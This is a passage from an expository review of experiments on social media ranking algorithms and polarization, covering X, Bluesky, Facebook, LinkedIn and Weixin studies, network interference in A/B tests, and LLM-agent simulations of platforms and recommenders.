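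The comparison should therefore test the difference directly. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the two effects would be equal and opposite, and their sum would be zero. For the index of all political questions, the sum is 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023, so the standard error of the sum is √(0.043² + 0.023²), or 0.049. The sum is 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the true sum were zero, a result at least that far from zero would occur about 4 times in 1,000, so the asymmetry in political attitudes is probably real.

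The same test gives a different result for engagement. The two effects sum to 0.140 − 0.055 = 0.085, which is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with full reversal even though only one of the effects is statistically significant.

The estimate for switching the algorithm off is also fairly precise, because that comparison had about three times as many people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.06. If the algorithm had earlier moved these users by 0.124, seven weeks without it reversed at most about a quarter of that.

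### Did the effects last, or did the groups differ?

That calculation assumes that the algorithm had once affected the people who started on the ranked feed as much as it affected the others during the experiment. The experiment can't confirm this, because it randomized only the feed people used during the seven weeks. Their earlier feed was their own choice or X's default. The 24% who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college graduates than the others, and 73% of them used X for hard news, compared with 68% of the others.

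Gauthier and colleagues checked whether such differences could explain the asymmetry. They reweighted each group to match the other's social and demographic characteristics, and the results held. They also used those characteristics and people's habits on X to predict who would have started on the chronological feed. If the differences explained the asymmetry, people with a high predicted chance should have responded differently from people with a low one, but they didn't.

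These checks cover only what the researchers measured. For instance, someone who switches off a default ranking may care more about controlling what they read and may react more strongly to posts from strangers. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved traits like these could contribute to the asymmetry.

Since the ranked feed was the default, many people who started on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before. If its effects lasted indefinitely, these people should still have had them, and switching it on again should have changed less than it did. They may have turned the ranked feed off almost immediately the first time, or the ranking may have changed after Musk bought the company. The earlier effects may also have faded.

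Nature Asia's summary of the study states that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". The experiment doesn't test this directly, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people to a feed for seven weeks, then randomly assign them again for another seven. Some would get the ranked feed and then the chronological one, while others would get the chronological feed both times. If the first group were still more conservative than the second at the end, the effect would have outlasted the feed that caused it. New users would be the best participants, because they would not have used the algorithm before.

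### What a null result from switching off can show

A null result from switching off an algorithm sets an upper limit on the likely effect of that one change on participants during the experiment. This is useful to a legislator who wants platforms to offer chronological feeds. The Facebook experiment gives good reason to doubt that such a feed would have made Americans noticeably less polarized within three months, and the feed might have shown them more untrustworthy content. Jennifer Pan, one of the study's lead researchers, said that a chronological feed was "no silver bullet" for problems such as polarization.

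The result doesn't rule out a large effect from the algorithm before the experiment. If Gauthier and colleagues had studied only the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, they would have found an effect of 0.017 standard deviations and might have concluded that X's ranking had no influence on political opinions. Their other comparison found an effect seven times as large.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting follows also help explain why the Facebook experiment found no effect. This is possible, but they didn't test it on Facebook. X's ranked feed also contained more political content than its chronological feed, while Facebook's contained less. Facebook's algorithm may have changed people's politics in earlier years in a way that three months couldn't undo, or it may never have had much effect. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off would give a null result either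 way.

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform avoid part of this problem because they also cut people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. But people who leave also lose messages from friends and hours of scrolling, so the result can't be attributed to the algorithm.

A three-month experiment can miss a small effect that accumulates over years. If a ranking increased affective polarization by 0.02 standard deviations a year and the increases lasted, the total after fifteen years would be 0.3 standard deviations. These experiments also don't show what would happen if everyone switched, because the participants' friends, politicians and newspapers continued to respond to the usual ranking. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized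 trials are poorly suited to outcomes such as the polarization of a whole society, where people influence one another.

The null result for affective polarization on X is harder to attribute to a lasting effect of earlier exposure, because it appeared both when people switched the algorithm on and when they switched it off. It is good evidence that seven weeks of X's 2023 ranking, compared with a chronological feed, did little to change how active users felt about the two parties. But ranking can change those feelings, since another experiment on X did so by moving hostile political posts up or down in the ranked feed.

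## Experiments that replace the ranking

Switching a ranking off changes many things at once, so opposite effects can cancel out, as may have happened in the 2020 Facebook experiment. To learn whether one kind of post has an effect, researchers have to move posts of that kind and leave the rest of the feed alone. Platforms often run such tests but rarely let outsiders design them. Researchers have found two ways to run them without a platform's help.

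### Two ways to take over a feed

One way is to change the feed inside the user's web browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with a browser extension, a small program that people add to their browser. *Science* published the study in 2025. The extension works in four steps:

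1. X sends the browser a batch of posts that its own ranking has chosen.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears on the screen and sends it to the researchers' server.
3. A language model on the server scores the text of the posts.
4. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the browser displays them.

This added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed. The control group had the same delay, so the delay can't explain a difference between the groups.

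A browser extension can rearrange only the few dozen posts that the platform sends, so researchers who want to show other posts have to supply them themselves. The method also doesn't work in phone apps.

The other way is to use an open network. Bluesky publishes every public post as it appears and lets anyone build a feed that users can choose as their default. Brady and ten colleagues (2026) used Bluesky for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in *Nature*. Their software collected about 20 million posts, labelled them, predicted which ones each participant would engage with, and ranked them. The team therefore controlled candidate generation as well as the final order. But their engagement ranking imitated those on large platforms, whereas Piccardi and colleagues modified the feed that X served.

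### Hostile political posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues wanted to know whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. They used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes that earlier researchers had identified as threats to democracy, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Before the researchers changed anything, about 32% of the posts that participants viewed were political, and a third of those were hostile.

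The participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. They joined in the summer of 2024 and used X normally for three days. For the next seven days, the extension changed the feeds of some participants. The study ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, which 727 people completed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second, which 529 people completed, it took hostile posts that fitted the reader's politics from other participants' feeds and inserted them, which raised exposure by 23%.

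Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group's (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Similar effects showed up in short surveys inside the feed. In those surveys, anger and sadness also fell by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in the first experiment and rose by as much in the second, but these changes didn't appear in the final survey.

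Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be very small. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted, and about three quarters of the participants reported no change in their experience of X. It is therefore unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody knows whether the effects last. The findings also apply only to people who see a fair amount of politics, since other feeds contain few political posts to move.

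### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady's team recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each user to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement but moved constructive posts up and moved down toxic posts and posts by people who post constantly.

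The engagement feed contained more posts that were political, emotional or about "us" and "them". Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content increased the most over the chronological feed, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The later figure can't apply to both, because Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%. It is probably the figure for outrage. The team hadn't planned to analyse the periods before and after the election separately, and one referee asked for the original analysis to come first.

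People with the engagement feed overestimated how much their own network disliked the other party. Oddly, they also underestimated how tolerant other users were of toxic posts. Brady suggests that toxic posts often appear alongside many objections, which makes disapproval look more common.

The feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or outraged posts under any feed, and even a doubling of that small number would be hard to detect. A referee asked the team to state how large an effect the data could rule out.

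The study was also small for measuring attitudes. As originally planned, it could reliably detect effects of 0.10 standard deviations, but a referee pointed to a much larger experiment that had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 on affective polarization. The team therefore made perceptions of other people its main outcome and treated participants' own animosity as exploratory. People with the chronological feed reported less animosity than those with the engagement feed, but the size of the difference is uncertain because, when the true effect is small, a small study can usually reach statistical significance only by overestimating it.

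### Ranking by approval across groups

Engagement ranking adds up predicted reactions, whichever side they come from, while bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose a language model estimates how valuable the average Democrat and the average Republican would find two posts, from 1 to 5. A post blaming Republicans for empty bread shelves scores 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, and a list of shops that still have bread scores 3 for each. The first post has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. If the ranking instead uses the lower of each post's two scores, so that enthusiasm on one side can't make up for dislike on the other, the list comes first, by 3 to 2.

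X uses this idea in Community Notes, a feature in which users add context to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments.

People also use "bridging" for qualities of the text itself. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has trained classifiers that score comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. These scores are easier to get because they don't require data on who approves of a comment. However, a compassionate post about abortion may still please only one side.

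### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested both kinds of bridging. They chose three rankings through a competition and added two based on Jigsaw's classifiers. Their browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users between September 2024 and February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in the control group and about 1,300 to 1,450 were in each of the five ranking groups.

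Of the two Jigsaw rankings, Uprank Bridging sorts posts by a bridging score, the average of six positive qualities. The other ranking starts with the same score and subtracts half of a score for manipulative persuasion, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and half of a score for toxicity. An alarmed but compassionate post that scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity would total 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. A calm post that scores 0.4 for bridging and zero for the others would rank below it under Uprank Bridging but above it under the other ranking.

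The table gives the estimated effects on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations, and on active time, in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.05.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarization | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with positive qualities | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered toxic or manipulative posts | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
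| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added news from 95 outlets, up to 15% of posts | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The five rankings, pooled together, reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings.

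The pooled result measures the average effect of expert-designed rankings on polarization, but it can't show which ranking works. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, and the researchers had committed to it in advance. The estimates for Add News and Diverse Approval differ by 0.033, which is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain the gap. The pooled effect has a p-value of about 0.02, but with ten planned outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require 0.005. The evidence for a reduction is therefore suggestive. All five estimates point the same way, which strengthens it somewhat, although the rankings share a control group and so aren't independent tests.

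The paper's main estimates are that time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. It presents these as averages over all five rankings, but they are almost identical to its separate estimates for the two Jigsaw rankings combined. A simple average of the five estimates would be only +0.13 on X and −0.29 on Facebook. The statistical model may explain the difference, because it compares people on the same date who are equally far into the experiment. The control group's time in the experiment is counted from September, when the Jigsaw rankings started. The other three rankings started in October, so the model may have had no control participants to match with them. The polarization result uses a different model, and its pooled estimate is close to the simple average of −0.026.

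### How large are the effects?

Stray and colleagues describe their reduction of about 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but their figure is for the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, while the earlier figure is for the rating of the other party alone. To put both on one scale, the table divides each change by 35 degrees, the standard deviation of the gap in Stray and colleagues' experiment. This requires assuming that feelings towards people's own party stayed the same in the earlier experiment.

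| Experiment | Change in the gap, in degrees (95% interval) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | −2.11 (−4.06 to −0.15) | −0.06 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | +2.48 (0.17 to 4.79) | +0.07 |
| Stray and colleagues, five rankings pooled | −1.48 (−3.02 to 0.06) | −0.04 |

Brady's team mainly measured perceptions, which don't fit this scale. The pooled change in the thermometer gap narrowly misses statistical significance. Only the full index, which includes questions about having friends in each party, shows a significant change.

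Both papers express their results in years. The gap in the United States has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year for decades, so a 1.5-degree reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. That sounds impressive partly because the yearly growth is small. The average gap was about 40 degrees, and the new rankings removed less than 4% of it. A randomly chosen person from the treated group would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 51% of the time.

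About half of the change in Stray and colleagues' index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Someone who rated their own party 80 and the other 30, and now rates them 75 and 30, counts as less polarized by this measure without liking their opponents any better. If the change in thermometer ratings split the same way, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in the shorter experiment.

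One possible reason is that the shorter experiment had much heavier users. They had X open in front of them for an average of 44 minutes a day, whereas people in the longer experiment were active for an average of about 3 minutes a day on X, 5.5 on Facebook and 2 on Reddit. The shorter experiment also targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility.

These results are consistent with the null result from the Facebook chronological feed experiment. Its margin of error was roughly 0.03 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.027.

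### Who stayed, and what the extension missed

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the longest experiment, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. Dropout was about equal across the rankings, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the results describe the 22% of installers who answered the final survey, along with those who answered only the survey before the election. These people may be unusually patient or interested in the payment. The final survey also came only three to four months after the rankings began, so the attitude results don't cover the experiment's full six months.

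The Bluesky study excluded 359 people for missing too many surveys and 166 for using the platform too little. Slightly more people left the chronological group than the other two, but the difference wasn't significant, and the results held under looser exclusion rules. When people who stayed missed a survey, the team filled in the average answer from others with the same feed. This makes answers within a group look more alike than they are, which can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

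Browser extensions leave out most of what people see on their phones. Stray and colleagues accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so more than half of what some participants saw may still have come from the ordinary ranking. If the effect is proportional to the share of use that gets the new ranking, and that share was half, changing the ranking for all of a participant's use would double the measured effect. The effect could be larger still if everyone had the new ranking.

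*Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes a 28-day experiment using Twilly, a phone app the researchers built to display a person's X timeline. The app blocked political leaders for some participants and all political content for others. According to the study's title, blocking leaders made people less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share low-credibility content. Twilly removes posts instead of reordering them, so the experiment tests a filter rather than a ranking. Attrition was about 50%, and participants could still open the normal X app, where the researchers neither changed nor recorded anything.

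Classifier errors also weaken these experiments. The classifier that found political posts for Diverse Approval was right 89.3% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines the share of political posts it finds with the share of its picks that are correct, was only 0.73. If 200 of 1,000 posts were political, a classifier with about this accuracy and F1 score could find 146 of them and wrongly pick 54 others. More than a quarter of the posts it replaced would not be political, and more than a quarter of the political posts would remain. Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller. But if a classifier flags one party's posts more readily than the other's, the ranking being tested has an unintended political slant.

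A classifier meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments, and one meant to detect profanity flagged constructive comments, so the researchers dropped both. They did not systematically check the language model they used to predict what Democrats and Republicans would value. Diverse Approval's weak result is therefore weak evidence of how bridging-based ranking would perform with real reactions from both sides.

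### Does a better feed cost engagement?

Platforms have a commercial reason to reject a ranking that makes people leave. Hiding toxic posts reduced use in Stalinski's experiment, but the newer experiments had more mixed results.

Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They suggest that any effect would be small, but their estimates don't quite support that. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A platform would care about a fall of one sixth, and the study was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

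On X, the two Jigsaw rankings raised active time by about 11% and the number of likes, replies and other actions by about 20%. The extra time could mean that people scrolled further to find something they wanted, but the increase in actions makes this less likely. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes make its ranking better for society without losing business. On Facebook, however, the same rankings cut active time by 6.5%. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day and didn't significantly change time on Facebook. A ranking that is good for business on one platform may therefore not be good for business on another.

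Changing the ranking can also worsen users' experience. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but one of the largest declines in reported experience, and it didn't improve knowledge of the news. But on Bluesky, people with the diversified feed said after the election that they enjoyed the platform more than people with the engagement feed did.

### Who decides what is prosocial?

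Stray and colleagues call their rankings "prosocial", meaning they are supposed to improve relations between people. Each ranking turns somebody's view of a good conversation into a number. Suppose a woman finds out that her water company has hidden contamination for years and writes a furious, accurate post blaming its directors. A ranking that uses a classifier for moral outrage and scapegoating could do harm by pushing the post down, because her neighbours need to see it.

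A supposedly neutral design involves such choices too. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and was only reducing the influence of extreme users. Yet the team's ranking explicitly lowered toxic posts and raised constructive ones. The team first called it "representative diversification" but changed the name after a referee objected that the feed wasn't representative in most respects. A referee also pointed out that the feed contained fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, even though the ranking was designed to promote them.

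Researchers can share these decisions with others. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight attitudes from earlier work and found no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans. Academic judges chose three of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, but Jigsaw partly funded the tests of the other two, which used its classifiers. For Add News, the researchers used reliability ratings from NewsGuard and Ad Fontes Media. Such ratings also involve judgement, and Huszár and colleagues' findings about news on Twitter depended on which company's ratings they used.

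Bridging-based ranking leaves more of the decision to users, since their approval determines which posts rank high. But someone still has to choose the groups. If the groups are the two main parties, a post about a problem that affects only a small minority may interest neither and rank low. Bluesky instead lets each person choose a feed, which avoids imposing one group's standard on everybody. However, the people who post the most hostile material might never choose a calmer feed, and those who do choose one will still live among people who haven't.

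## Effects on the whole network: interference, group experiments and simulation

People who switch to a calmer feed still get replies from people who haven't, so the effect of a new ranking on individuals can differ from its effect when the whole platform adopts it. A simple model shows by how much:

*Y* = *a* + *bZ* + *cS*

*Y* is an outcome for one user, such as minutes spent on the app. *Z* is 1 if that user has the new ranking and 0 if not, and *S* is the share of all users who have it. So *b* is the effect of the new ranking in a user's own feed, and *c* is the effect of everyone else having it too.

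In an individual experiment, users with the new ranking average *a* + *b* + *cS* and the others average *a* + *cS*, so the difference between them is *b*. Both groups use the same platform, so *S* is the same for both and *cS* cancels out, however many people take part. If the platform switches everyone from the old ranking to the new one, *Z* and *S* both go from 0 to 1, and the average changes by *b* + *c*.

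Suppose a new ranking hides insults, and people who read fewer insults write fewer. The number of insulting replies a user receives depends on what other people read, so *b* is zero. Let *a* be 10 insults a week and *c* be −4. If half of all users get the new ranking, both groups receive 8 insults a week, and the experiment shows no effect. If everyone gets it, the number falls from 10 to 6.

The table adds two more invented cases. In the second, a feed with more viral posts keeps each user on the app longer, but ordinary people post less because fewer friends see their posts, and everyone's feed gets duller. In the third, people who share more give their friends more to share.

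| Outcome | *b* | *c* | Individual experiment finds | Changing everyone's ranking causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults received per week | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Minutes on the app per day | +2 | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| Posts shared per week | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

This is interference, which also affected Twitter's comparison of personalized and chronological feeds. For simplicity, every user in the model affects every other user equally. In reality, people mostly affect those they interact with, so researchers can recover part of *c*.

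### Randomizing groups of connected users

Researchers can divide a network into clusters of people who interact a lot, then randomly assign whole clusters, rather than individuals, to the new ranking or the old one. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2017) works out what this design measures when *S* is the share of a user's connections who have the new ranking.

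Suppose users have an average share *ρ* of their connections inside their own cluster, and half of the clusters get the new ranking. On average, a share *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/2 of a treated user's connections also have it, compared with (1 − *ρ*)/2 for an untreated user. The difference is *ρ*, so with many clusters the experiment estimates about *b* + *ρc*. In the example of the insults, an experiment using clusters with *ρ* = 0.4 would show a fall of 1.6 insults a week instead of the full 4, while an individual experiment would show no fall. If the model is right, running both designs at once and subtracting the individual result from the cluster result gives *ρc*, which can be divided by *ρ* to get *c*.

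Pouget-Abadie and colleagues ran both designs at the same time on LinkedIn in August 2016 to test a new feed ranking. They used 3,000 clusters, and 28% of connections were between members of the same cluster. Before the launch, the two designs gave similar results. Two months after it, the cluster design gave a higher estimate of the effect on engagement, which suggests that *c* was positive. The paper reports a p-value of 0.048 for the difference, but its rounded figures imply about 0.054, so the evidence is borderline.

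Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, found clearer differences at Facebook. One experiment changed the ranking of job advertisements to favour jobs with few applications, and the team counted applications to jobs that had none yet. The new ranking raised this number by 71.8% (plus or minus 5.1 percentage points) when they randomized individual users, and by 49.7% (plus or minus 17.8) when they randomized commuting zones, areas where people live and work.

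The individual experiment overstated the effect because both groups were applying for the same jobs. Users with the new ranking often applied first, so when someone in the control group applied for the same job, it no longer counted as a job without applications. The new ranking therefore raised the number of first applications from its own users and lowered the number from the control group.

Randomizing whole areas also let the team measure effects on employers, who would otherwise have received applications from both groups. Employers became 17.0% more likely to post another job, although the margin of error was nearly as large (15.7 points). There are fewer than 20,000 commuting zones worldwide, so this design is much less precise than one that randomizes millions of people.

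Facebook's second experiment is a real example of *b* being close to zero when *c* is not. It changed the buttons for replying to stories (short posts) rather than the ranking. People with the new buttons sent about 24% fewer emoji replies under both designs. Every reply reaches someone else, so if everyone had the new buttons, people should also receive about 24% fewer. In the individual experiment, the number of emoji replies received did not change significantly (+0.7%, plus or minus 2.4 points). In the cluster experiment, it fell by 6.4%, about a quarter of the expected amount. Only about 40% of interactions stayed within a cluster, so people with the new buttons still received many replies from people with the old ones.

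Clusters work badly in densely connected networks. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) reports that dividing LinkedIn into 10,000 equal clusters leaves the average member with 80% of their connections outside their own cluster. The paper's alternative starts with about 200,000 people, called egos. For each ego, a coin toss decides whether all of that person's connections get the new feature, while the egos all have the same version. Any difference between the two groups of egos must then come from their connections, so the design measures *c* without *b*.

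Many egos share connections, and each connection can belong to only one ego's group. If a quarter of each ego's connections belong to other groups, and half of those get the feature, then the feature reaches 87.5% of connections for egos whose group was assigned it and 12.5% for the other egos. The experiment then recovers only three quarters of *c*. It also requires assigning a version to about 10 million people to measure the effect on 200,000 egos, and it misses effects that travel further than one connection, such as a change in what newspapers publish.

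### Randomizing creators as well as viewers

Some changes apply to creators, such as a boost for newcomers. Giving the boost to half of the creators and comparing their results with the other half's produces a biased estimate, because creators compete for the same viewers. According to *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), a study at the Chinese video platform Douyin, this bias can be as large as the effect itself.

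In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) showed that the bias can even reverse a result. For eight days in 2024, they tested a new algorithm for choosing paid promotional videos on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese short-video platform. They divided viewers and creators into three worlds, and viewers could see promoted videos only from creators in their own world. The new algorithm applied to half of the creators in the first world, all of them in the second and none in the third.

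In the first world, videos with the new algorithm got 56% of the impressions and the others got 44%, which looks like a gain of 27% (56/44). But each advertising slot shows one video, so most of that gain consisted of impressions taken from other creators and would disappear if everyone had the new algorithm. The new algorithm also showed videos to different kinds of viewers, which distorted the comparison further.

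The researchers tracked three confidential measures of viewer engagement. On one, the usual comparison between creators found a significant improvement, but the comparison between the second and third worlds found a significant decline. On another, the usual comparison found an improvement, but the separate worlds showed no effect. On the third, both methods found an improvement. Zhan and colleagues also developed a statistical correction that models which video the algorithm would choose, and it came close to the separate-worlds result on all three measures.

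Splitting viewers and creators into separate worlds itself reduces viewing, because the best match for a viewer is usually worse in a smaller pool of videos. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *The Price of Isolation*. In a test with no treatment, two groups, each with 10% of viewers, saw new and little-known content. One group saw it from 70% of creators and the other from 10%. With fewer creators, view time for this content fell by 12.3%, and the number of stories watched to the end fell by 19.0%. When 2% of viewers saw content from 2% of creators, view time fell by 29.8%.

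If both worlds in an experiment are equally small, they lose about the same amount of view time, so the comparison can still be fair. But the result then applies to a platform with worse recommendations than the one that would adopt the change. Shen and colleagues estimate that keeping the loss of view time to 5% would require 47% of all viewers and creators in each world, so only one experiment could run at a time. Losses across the whole feed were about ten times smaller, so the problem matters most for experiments on new creators and unfamiliar content.

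### When two rankings learn from the same data

Interference can also occur between people who never see each other's posts. If one group's ranking algorithm recommends unfamiliar videos and one of them proves popular, the other group's algorithm can start recommending it too, because both are trained on shared data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

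An experiment on a large recommender system found evidence of interference between rankings trained on shared data. The experiment boosted recent content in some countries but not in others. In the countries without the boost, people engaged more with the boosted content if their country's viewing had previously overlapped more with that of the treated countries. The platform could instead train each ranking only on data from the users who see it, but less data makes recommendations worse, possibly more for one ranking than for the other.

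A recommender can also learn something its operators didn't intend. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is that the campaign revealed a demand for the promoted content that ordinary use had not, and the recommender then learned to serve it. An evaluation that treated the ranking as fixed would have missed this effect.

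### Changing a whole platform at different times

A platform can avoid dividing its users by giving everyone the new ranking on some days and the old one on others. In this switchback design, *S* goes all the way from 0 to 1. But effects carry over from one period to the next. If people follow angrier accounts on a day with the new ranking, they still follow those accounts the next day, when the old ranking is back. A switchback is therefore much better for measuring quick effects, such as advertisers competing for slots, than changes in the follow network.

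In a staggered rollout, regions get the new ranking at different times and keep it. Suppose the north adopts it in January and the south in July. By June, weekly insults have fallen from 10 to 7 per user in the north, and from 10 to 9 in the south because an election campaign has ended. Subtracting the south's change from the north's gives an estimated effect of −2 weekly insults per user. If other regions adopt the ranking later, each provides another comparison, so a coincidence in one region is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

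Introducing a ranking one region at a time leaves time for people to change whom they follow and for local creators to adapt. However, the estimated effect is right only if the regions would otherwise have changed in parallel, and it is too small if people in one region also read posts from another. Researchers should compare each newly switched region only with regions still waiting, because effects may still be growing in those that switched earlier. This comparison is no longer possible once the last region adopts the ranking.

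All these designs need the platform's cooperation, and even a region is a small part of a global network. A change in what creators around the world produce would reach every region at once, so a comparison between regions would miss it.

### Simulating a network

A simulation can change the ranking for everyone and run the same network twice, once with each ranking. It needs four parts:

1. Agents, which stand for users and have traits such as age and political views.
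2. A feed, which decides which posts each agent gets.
3. An update rule, which decides what agents do with those posts and how their actions change the next feed.
4. An outcome to measure, such as how many follows cross party lines.

Older simulations usually used a formula as the update rule. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) instead used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to select the actions of 500 agents with traits from a large survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Its feed had ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't follow.

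The agents started without political camps but soon formed them. On average over five runs, the network scored −0.84 on an index that runs from −1 (all follows stay within a political group) to 1 (all follows cross between groups), so about 92% of follows stayed within a group. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

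Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes to the platform. The first four affected only the five posts from strangers.

| Change | Most followers of any user | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | Much less inequality, but a stronger link between partisanship and influence |
| Fewer heavily reposted posts | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
| More posts from the other side | 188 | Little change |
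| More posts showing empathy and reasoning | 168 | A weaker link between partisanship and influence and a few more follows across groups, but slightly more inequality |
| Hidden repost and follower counts | 190 | More following and reposting, but little change in the network |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little change |

Promoting empathy and reasoning reduced political separation more than any other change, but about 87% of follows were still within a group. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic design of social media, in which emotional sharing determines who gains followers, and that better ranking may not be enough to fix them.

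Larooij and Törnberg go too far when they say that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms, because half of each basic feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen for their popularity. Replacing those with the newest posts cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, so in this model the ranking caused much of the inequality. Their claim is stronger for political separation, which remained after the change. They also treat their results as upper limits on what such changes could achieve, since they tested extreme versions. But a real platform could also rerank posts from followed accounts, which they did not test.

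### A recommender that keeps learning

The ranking rules in that simulation were fixed, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated recommenders that learn from their users in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*. An "information cocoon" is the narrow range of content that can result from this feedback loop. The researchers compared two conventional recommenders, which score items directly, with two generative ones, which generate a short sequence of codes identifying an item.

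The simulation used Amazon data on 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games. A language model wrote a profile of each buyer from past purchases and then simulated that buyer's choices. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated buyer received five recommendations and chose one, and the recommender was retrained on the choices.

Users' recommendations became more alike with the conventional recommenders than with the generative ones. Overlap is measured as Mosnar and colleagues did for hashtags, by dividing the number of items two lists share by the number of different items across both. Two lists of five with one item in common contain nine different items, so their overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. For office products, the average overlap at the end was 0.223 and 0.138 for the conventional recommenders, and 0.108 and 0.064 for the generative ones. The generative recommenders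 also generally kept a wider range of product categories.

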